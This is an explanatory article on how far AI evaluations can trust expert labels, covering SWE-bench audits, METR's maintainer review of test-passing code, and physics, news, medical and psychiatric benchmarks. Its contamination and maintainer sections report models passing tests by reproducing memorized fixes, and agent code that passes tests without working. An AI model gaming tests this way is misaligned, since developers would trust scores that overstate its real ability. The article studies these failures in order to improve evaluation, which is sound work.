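Even inaccurate judges can be worth keeping. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a judge that is right on 30% of yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right on 70%, because the developer can reverse its answers. Li combined the verdicts of up to 174 automatic judges and used labelled cases to turn the verdicts into probabilities. On all four test sets, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate.

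This helps teams decide which individual verdicts to trust, and so which cases to send to an expert. But Li used half of each dataset for calibration, between 175 and about 1,500 labelled pairs of answers. Few teams short of expert labels could do the same.

### Comparing two agents

Developers often care less about an agent's exact pass rate than about whether the new version beats the old one. Gao and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the difference between two systems' scores on the same case. If judge verdicts are plentiful, the share of expert labels saved at the same precision is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the experts'. A squared correlation of 0.4 means about 40% fewer labels.

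A judge can be accurate about each version of an agent and still have a low value here. If both versions solve the easy cases and fail the hard ones, the judge can be accurate about each by telling easy cases from hard ones, even if it can't tell the two versions apart.

On six sets of machine translations with human scores, the corrected comparisons were consistently more precise than comparisons based on human scores alone. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals from one automatic metric contained the true difference about 30% of the time.

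The largest gain in these tests came simply from scoring both systems on the same texts. Using different texts raised the variance of the corrected comparison by between 11% and 167%, depending on the dataset. A developer may save more expert time by having the old and new agents investigate the same incidents than by buying a better judge.

### Correcting towards a wrong label

All these methods treat the expert labels as correct. Prediction-powered inference counts any difference between the judge and the expert as the judge's error.

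Suppose 70% of an agent's runs are good, but the experts wrongly fail one good run in ten, perhaps because they were all taught the same outdated rule. They will pass only 63% of runs. The correction would then lower a perfect judge's result from 70% to 63%. With 2,000 judge-only runs and 100 expert labels, the margin of error would be about 5 points, compared with more than 9 for the expert labels alone. The developer would be more confident in a wrong estimate, with an interval that no longer includes the true rate of 70%.

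Ordinary disagreement between experts also biases the correction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model differences between annotators. If one strict expert labels the sample, the correction shifts the judge towards that expert's standard, as the stricter Volvo engineer's labels would have done.

Using fewer labels also means that each wrong label changes the result more. In a plain average of 2,000 expert labels, one wrong label moves the pass rate by 0.05 points. When 100 labels correct 2,000 judge verdicts at full weight, one wrong label moves it by a whole point. Under active sampling, a wrong label on a run that had a 1 in 32 chance of selection moves it by 1.6 points. It is therefore worth spending some of the money saved on labels to have a second expert check the remaining ones, starting with those that carry the most weight.

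## SWE-bench Verified: errors in expert-checked answers

Statistical correction removes a model judge's bias only if the expert labels are right. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of coding agents, shows that many mistakes can remain after three people have checked every item.

Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reported a fault or asked for a change, and a programmer wrote a fix along with automatic tests for it. The agent gets the user's report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the original fix, so it should show whether the agent solved the problem. The second set passes on both, and shows whether the agent broke something that used to work.

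Experts decide beforehand whether each problem is fair. They don't judge the agent's code, which is run against hidden tests. Many problems are unfair because programmers write these tests with one particular fix in mind. In one problem from the original SWE-bench, a user complained that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

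### Three reviewers for each problem

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems from the original set. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The developers had passed a qualifying test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully, but they didn't necessarily know the projects whose code they were reading.

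At least one reviewer objected to the description in 38.3% of problems and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems for these and other faults. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the removed problems were impossible.

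OpenAI knew that this strict rule would discard some sound problems, and accepted that in return for more confidence in the rest.

### What the reviewers missed

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the audited problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

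In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One problem involves a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. A user wanted the diagrams to show the type of each variable, such as text or a number, when the code stated it. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load it by name, but the problem description never mentions it. An agent whose code draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

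In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests check all three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the set. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would therefore score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

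Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier given a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They were confident partly because three people had already checked each problem.

Even with three reviewers per problem, many flawed problems can get through if most of the original set is flawed. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,699 problems had a serious flaw, and each reviewer independently noticed it 60% of the time. All three would miss it in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of those problems, or about 77. The real number would be higher if reviewers tended to overlook the same flaws, such as a test that passes only if the solution uses a particular function name.

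### Answers seen in training

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the test was contamination, which means that a model has seen the problems or their answers in training. This was likely because the projects and their fixes are public. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one original fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another, including line numbers, when told only the problem's identifier.

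Contamination raises scores, while the flaws OpenAI found in the tests lower them. But a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unreasonable test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that wasn't explicitly in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced it.

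Suppose two agents each solve 400 of the 418 problems without known flaws. One passes none of the 82 flawed problems and scores 80.0%. The other has memorized enough to pass 31 of them and scores 86.2%, though it is no better at programming.

Repairing the tests wouldn't solve contamination, because models already trained on the answers could still reproduce them. Writing new, private problems would solve it, but their tests could be just as flawed.

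OpenAI next recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and shows less sign of contamination. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automatic analysis, and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

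Some of these flaws help the agent. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The investigating agents put this at 4.1%. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which is hard to explain without some undeserved or lucky passes.

### Wrong answers in physics and news

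*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that faculty and graduate researchers found serious faults in six widely used physics tests, even though physics answers should be easier to check than code because many are a single number or formula. The researchers examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol on three of the tests and concluded that the model was actually wrong in four.

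Many of the errors came from the grading program rather than the reference answer. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the program gave the model no credit.

The researchers didn't have the official answers for a fourth test, CritPt, so they worked out their own, covering 56 of its 70 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 with their original wording, while its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. The choice of questions can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed the other 14.

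Experts also make mistakes in solving problems they write themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists that a leading specialist could typically solve in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the researchers consulted the physicists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's. If there had been four such errors and nobody had caught them, its score would have been 90% instead of 98%.

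News claims leave more room for argument than physics problems, where a physicist can settle a dispute by going through the derivation. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had experts and a model judge each decide whether claims in AI-written answers about politics were true. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had called true and the judge had called false. In 60% of cases, they found that the judge was right or that the claim was ambiguous in some specific way. One answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A reader could easily check the general point and miss the word "all".

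But the 60% is not the experts' error rate. Experts were told to call a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims as true. Wilde and colleagues don't separate ambiguous claims that experts marked as true under this rule from real mistakes. Agreement among the experts was also low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39), mainly because some applied the standard more strictly than others.

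Still, counting the 60% in the judge's favour raises the share of its "false" verdicts that were correct or defensible to about 85%. These figures imply that the experts' original labels supported only about 62% of the "false" verdicts.

### An established diagnosis or a doctor's opinion

The source of a test's answers determines whether the test can show that a system is better than the experts. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, named the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

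The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same test, uses the final diagnosis in the published case as the correct answer. Doctors have usually reached that diagnosis with the results of a biopsy, laboratory test or other decisive investigation, so nobody has to decide which of two doctors has the better judgment. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal admitted to MAI-DxO, when asked, that he had drunk hand sanitiser, and a blood test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis.

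If the answer to each hard case had instead been the opinion of one physician who was right 36% of the time, that physician would score 100%, and MAI-DxO's score would fall from 83% to about 30% to 36%, not counting any cases where both made the same mistake. MAI-DxO and the physician could both be right in at most 36% of cases, and if their successes were unrelated, the figure would be 0.83 × 0.36 = 30%.

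Grading against a published diagnosis still requires some expert judgment, because someone has to decide whether "bacterial endocarditis" is close enough to a more specific name for the same heart infection. In the earlier paper, a model judge made that decision using a rubric written by physicians, who checked 112 of its verdicts. They disagreed with five, and thought the judge had been too strict in four of those. So few errors can't account for a gap of 47 points.

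The comparison has other limits. The earlier paper's physicians were all generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and the *Science* study didn't include specialist teams either. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy. A system that always suspected something rare might do well on these cases but cause a lot of needless worry in a clinic. An answer is also established only if someone carried out the decisive investigation, so a test built from such answers leaves out patients who recovered before anyone found out what was wrong.

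### When the system is as accurate as the answer key

A few wrong answers in the answer key matter little while the system makes many mistakes. As the system improves, the key's errors remain and make up a larger share of all errors.

Suppose a test has 2,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 100 (5%) of them. Assume that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and that the questions are open-ended enough that two wrong answers never match.

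| True accuracy of the system | Measured score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.5% | 670 | 70 (10%) |
| 90% | 85.5% | 290 | 90 (31%) |
| 95% | 90.3% | 195 | 95 (49%) |
| 99% | 94.1% | 119 | 99 (83%) |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100 | 100 (100%) |

When a system is as accurate as the answer key, about half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. When the system is 99% accurate, five out of six are. A developer who studies these failures to find what to improve will spend most of the time on problems the system has already solved, and training the system to match the key would make it worse.

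The measured score is less misleading than the list of failures. In this example, it still rises with true accuracy, and it ranks two systems correctly if the key's mistakes affect both equally. That ranking is unreliable when one system shares those mistakes, as when a model gains points for repeating its judge's errors. The score can't show that a system is good enough for a job that allows one mistake in a hundred answers, because even a perfect system would appear to make five.

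This can happen once the system is about as accurate as the answer key, even if it is no better than the best expert. An expert may have written the key in a hurry, while tired, or outside their speciality.

### Checking only the disagreements

The obvious repair is to have an expert recheck only the answers where a strong model differs from the key, much as Ismail and colleagues did with a clinician's verdicts. In the example above, a model that is right 95% of the time would differ from the key on 195 questions, including all 100 where the key is wrong. Otherwise, the expert would have to recheck all 2,000 to find every error.

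That works so well only because two wrong answers never matched, whereas two wrong pass-or-fail labels for the same run always do. Suppose experts mislabel 100 of 1,000 runs, and a model also mislabels 100, including 40 of the same runs. The model and the experts disagree on 60 + 60 = 120 runs, so the model's measured accuracy is 88%, slightly below its true 90%. If a careful reviewer then settles all 120 correctly, this removes 60 of the experts' mistakes but leaves the 40 that the model shares, which are still counted as correct for the model. Its measured accuracy rises to 94%.

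Every correction was right, but the score is now further from the model's true accuracy. A second model that is also right 90% of the time, but makes none of those 40 mistakes, would score 86% on the corrected labels, so the review has produced an 8-point gap between two equally accurate models.

Open-ended answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. TheoPhysEval's answers are mostly numbers that nobody could guess, so a model and a physicist will rarely arrive at the same wrong one unless they make the same mistake. On a problem about four-dimensional black holes, two of the weaker agents used formulas from a paper that apply in five dimensions. If the physicist had made that mistake too, the answers would have matched and nobody would have checked them again. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

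Ansari and colleagues saved effort in a similar way. On four of their six tests, they reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and removed those they found flawed, so flawed questions that the model had passed at least once stayed in. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 31 points, compared with 29 for Claude Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One would expect this order if selecting questions by GPT-5.6-Sol's failures favoured that model, though a more capable model may also gain more from a fair test.

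OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same gap. The 82 flawed problems it found are a minimum, because nobody rechecked the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Most tests that accept a bad fix would belong to those 362 problems. The two audits that started from o3's or GPT-5.6-Sol's failures could therefore show that scores were too low, but were unlikely to show that scores were too high.

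The remedy is for experts to also review a random sample of the cases where the model and the key agree. In the pass-or-fail example there are 880 of these, and 40 are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain four or five mistakes on average, enough for the developer to see that the corrected score is too high and estimate roughly by how much. Together with the 120 disagreements, experts would review 220 cases instead of 1,000. At half an hour per case and $100 an hour, this would cost $11,000 instead of $50,000.

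To limit anchoring, the reviewer shouldn't know which cases are disagreements or which of two answers came from the model. The expert who wrote the original answer is a poor choice of reviewer because they may defend it. For coding agents, checking a sample of the agreements means reading code that passed the tests, as software maintainers have done for the research organisation METR.

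## Software maintainers: METR's review of code that passes the tests

A coding agent's change can pass every hidden test in SWE-bench Verified and still be one that the project would refuse. That decision belongs to maintainers, the developers who look after an open-source project and choose which proposed changes to merge into its code. METR asked four of them to make it in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

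### Reviewing code without knowing who wrote it

Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the models scored about as well on those 95 as on the full set.

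The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 seem to be changes that failed the tests and that METR used to check whether the tests reject good work.

Maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, where their projects normally discuss changes. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason, then rated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR didn't tell maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code, though it acknowledges that they could sometimes have guessed from the style. Maintainers saw different models' attempts at the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

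The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. The automated checks that usually run on a proposed change weren't available, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. Overlooking missing tests favoured the agents.

### Merged work, reviewed again

Maintainers can also reject good work. To measure how often, METR took a random half of the problems and resubmitted for review the 47 original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes in the study, but not that these had been merged. They accepted 32 of the 47 (68%).

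This control added only about 16% to the number of reviews, and without it METR might have blamed the agents for every rejection. But the 15 rejections may have happened because a maintainer judged the same code differently on different days, because two maintainers disagreed, or because a project's standards had risen since the merge.

Some of the merged changes may also have had faults. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding test built with maintainers, uses a reference solution that differs from the merged change in 80% of its tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Closer review had often found subtle cases that the merged code handled badly. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged code.

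METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the rate for merged human work:

adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, because they accept merged human work twice as often. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

It takes stronger assumptions to read that 50% as the share of the model's changes that are good enough to merge. All 47 human changes would have to be good, and maintainers would have to reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. If they do accept some bad ones, the calculation becomes:

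share that is good = (share accepted − share of bad changes accepted) / (0.68 − share of bad changes accepted)

If maintainers accept one bad change in ten, the result is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41 instead of 0.50. METR's control can't measure how often this happens, because it included only changes that a project had approved. METR could measure it by adding changes with known faults without telling the maintainers. Planted errors could similarly show how many wrong drafts Datadog's reviewers approve.

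The 68% is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, because it is based on 47 changes. Dividing an acceptance rate of 34% by it could therefore give anything from 42% to 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

### The gap between tests and maintainers

After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures imply the following rough averages for the five models:

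| | Share of all attempts | Share of changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 34% | 58% |

METR says roughly half of passing changes are not mergeable, even after the adjustment, though the table suggests a little over 40%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports rejections of between half and two thirds of passing changes, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

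The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have unusually high standards, but it had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could equally come from one strict person, as happened with the Volvo engineers.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. Among the 27 problems it checked, it found only one where the tests had rejected a good change, but it hadn't chosen those problems at random, and OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If the tests wrongly failed every attempt at that share of problems, and maintainers would have accepted 58% of those attempts, the maintainers' figure would rise by about 10 points, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

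The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than automated scores.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. The exact numbers are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

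### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting code. It might be poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. It might break something else in the project. Or it might not solve the problem, despite passing the tests.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed but didn't work. Many of Claude Opus 4's attempts passed tests that earlier models would have failed, and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than Anthropic's models.

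Better tests could catch a change that passes the existing tests but doesn't work. Poor quality is harder to test for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the first version of Cognition's test, gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send every warning through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the first line will go to the new destination and the rest will still go to the error output. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the change.

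Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that whether style is good or bad comes down to the maintainer's opinion. That is partly true, and the repeated review of merged work supports it, but the split warning would cause a practical problem regardless of opinions about style.

METR (2025) had earlier run a smaller study of larger changes, with its own staff as reviewers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes the staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality. If the maintainers in the later study had counted missing tests, they would probably have accepted even fewer changes.

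The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four changes mergeable. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so an agent's rejected change could still save time, which a rejection alone doesn't show.

### Almost good enough

The maintainers' progress ratings show how much a yes-or-no label can exaggerate disagreement. On average, they rated the merged human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable. They rejected 15 of the 47 changes but rated only about seven below 80%, so at least eight of the rejected changes must have been rated 80% or higher.

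Suppose two maintainers rate the same change at 88% and 92%, and each accepts anything at 90% or above. Their ratings differ by four points, but one rejects the change and the other accepts it. When Cohen's kappa is calculated from their verdicts, this disagreement counts the same as one where one maintainer found the code useless and the other found it excellent.

Near misses account for some of the agents' shortfall, but most of it remains under a more lenient pass mark. If every change rated at least 80% counts as a pass, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers falls from 34.9 points to 23.8. By the same rough calculation as in the table, about 59% of the agents' test-passing changes would then succeed, compared with 85% of the human ones. The agents' success rate would be about 31% lower than the human one, instead of 42% lower under the maintainers' own verdicts.

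Asking reviewers for a rating as well as a verdict adds little time to a review and lets a developer see which rejections were close. Agreeing on the pass mark beforehand would also help, but few companies seem to have done so for AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing such code and applied them consistently. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

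### First drafts and finished work

The agents had one attempt at each problem. Human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it, and the merged changes were their finished versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and a round of comments might fix more. The study shows how much work remains after the first attempt, which matters to anyone who reviews the code.

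METR suggests that the gap makes one of its earlier results slightly less surprising. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models could already solve about half of the benchmark's problems. That result may no longer hold. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026. However, its newer experiment couldn't measure the effect reliably, partly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

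The models in the maintainer study are also well out of date. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argued that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, included no repeat of the study with newer models.

### Maintainers' criteria applied to newer models

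FrontierCode is the closest thing to an update of METR's review. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of those faults scores zero, and other changes earn points for meeting weighted criteria. In the first version, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the harder second version with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

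These scores show that strong models still often fell short of maintainers' written standards in late 2026, but they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. Cognition deliberately made the tasks hard and the instructions brief. Tests and a model judge apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads each change, and there is no human acceptance rate for normalising the scores. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure coding ability.

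Writing the criteria took 40 hours per task, or 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. That would cost $720,000 at $120 an hour, the top advertised rate for software engineers. Lu and colleagues run each model five times, which produces 750 changes at each level of reasoning effort. Having maintainers review those changes by hand would cost $30,000 at the same rate, assuming 20 minutes each. The written criteria would pay for themselves after 24 such rounds, provided the judge applied them as the maintainers would.

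### Faults in accepted code

Maintainers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software run faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Of 28 merged fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can show that the fix didn't break anything, but not that it made the program faster. FrontierCode guards against a similar problem by running an agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

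*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human changes needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% were written by the agent that made the original change.

If maintainers in METR's study overlooked faults at similar rates, its adjusted figures overstate how much of the agents' code was good enough to merge. A maintainer can see from reading a change that it ignores the project's conventions, but may have to run the code to find out that it is no faster.

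## Psychiatrists: when experts disagree on principle

A psychiatrist can't test a chatbot's reply to a distressed person the way a software maintainer can run a fix and measure whether it makes a program faster, because whether the reply helps depends on what the person does over the following months. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists would still agree on which replies were good.

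### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers invented 90 messages that someone with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the writer described it. In one, the writer admits only that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate" and that mornings are hard. In a more direct version, the writer reports drinking far more than before. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered every message, for a total of 360 replies.

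Three psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. On every factor 5 was the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm meant no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, making practice ratings and discussing their differences. They then scored the replies alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies:

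intraclass correlation = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover variation)

Suppose the variation, measured as variance, is 0.2 between replies, 0.2 between strict and lenient raters, and 0.3 for everything else. The intraclass correlation is then 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If raters always gave the same reply the same score, the correlation would be 1.

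| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Average, psychiatrist A | Average, psychiatrist B | Average, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
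| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

No factor reached the usual minimum of 0.40. Koo and Li (2016) set a higher minimum of 0.5 in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, though they add that no standard value exists.

### Worse than chance

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply explains what an AI can't do and when to see a professional. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. Alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the scores at random:

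alpha = 1 − actual disagreement / disagreement after shuffling

A value of −0.203 therefore means about 20% more disagreement than chance would produce. A consistent difference in strictness between raters can cause this. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they disagree on every reply. If the ratings were shuffled, about half the pairs would match, so the actual disagreement is about twice what chance would produce, and alpha is about −1.

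The psychiatrists disagreed in a similar way. On boundaries, A scored replies 1.69 points higher than C on average, on a scale only four points long. If each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average score, the three scores for each reply would have been an average of 0.69 points from their mean. The actual average distance was about 0.77 points, so steady differences between the psychiatrists account for most of it.

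Subtracting that gap wouldn't make the psychiatrists agree, though. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%) and to 163 of the 170 that A rated 4 (96%), so whatever led A to give a 4 made almost no difference to C's score.

Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. Scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies to suicidal messages and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602, although Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the areas of greatest disagreement. The differences between topics are modest. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 differ from their mean by an average of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 by 0.67. The pattern is clearer among the ten most disputed replies, seven of which concerned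 suicide or self-harm.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences in how much risk psychiatrists tolerate and how firmly they think a chatbot should direct someone in danger. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. One psychiatrist may want an immediate instruction to call a crisis line, while another may worry that a person who receives a standard warning will stop talking. A poor reply about ADHD does less harm, so this conflict matters less there.

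### Three views of one reply

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if nothing could. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C stressed that advice suited to one community might be wrong for another. Because a chatbot can't know who is reading, C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

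Suppose the person with the bad mornings gets a short, polite reply. It explains that heavy drinking often creeps up, that stopping suddenly can be dangerous for someone who drinks every day, and that a family doctor can help plan a safe reduction. It doesn't mention that an AI wrote it. These scores are invented, but they follow the interviews:

| Factor | A: safety first | B: keeping the person engaged | C: cultural context | Average |
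|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Empathy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Boundaries | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Actionability | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |

A would send the reply unchanged because it warns of the one real danger and refers the person to a doctor. B would want it to respond to how the person feels and suggest something to do tonight. C would add the reminder about AI, and might ask whether the person has a doctor, or family they could admit their drinking to.

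The average for boundaries is close to 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive. This reply has no disclaimer and isn't too directive, so that description doesn't fit it. A majority vote with a pass mark of 4 would pass the reply on boundaries and leave no record of C's objection.

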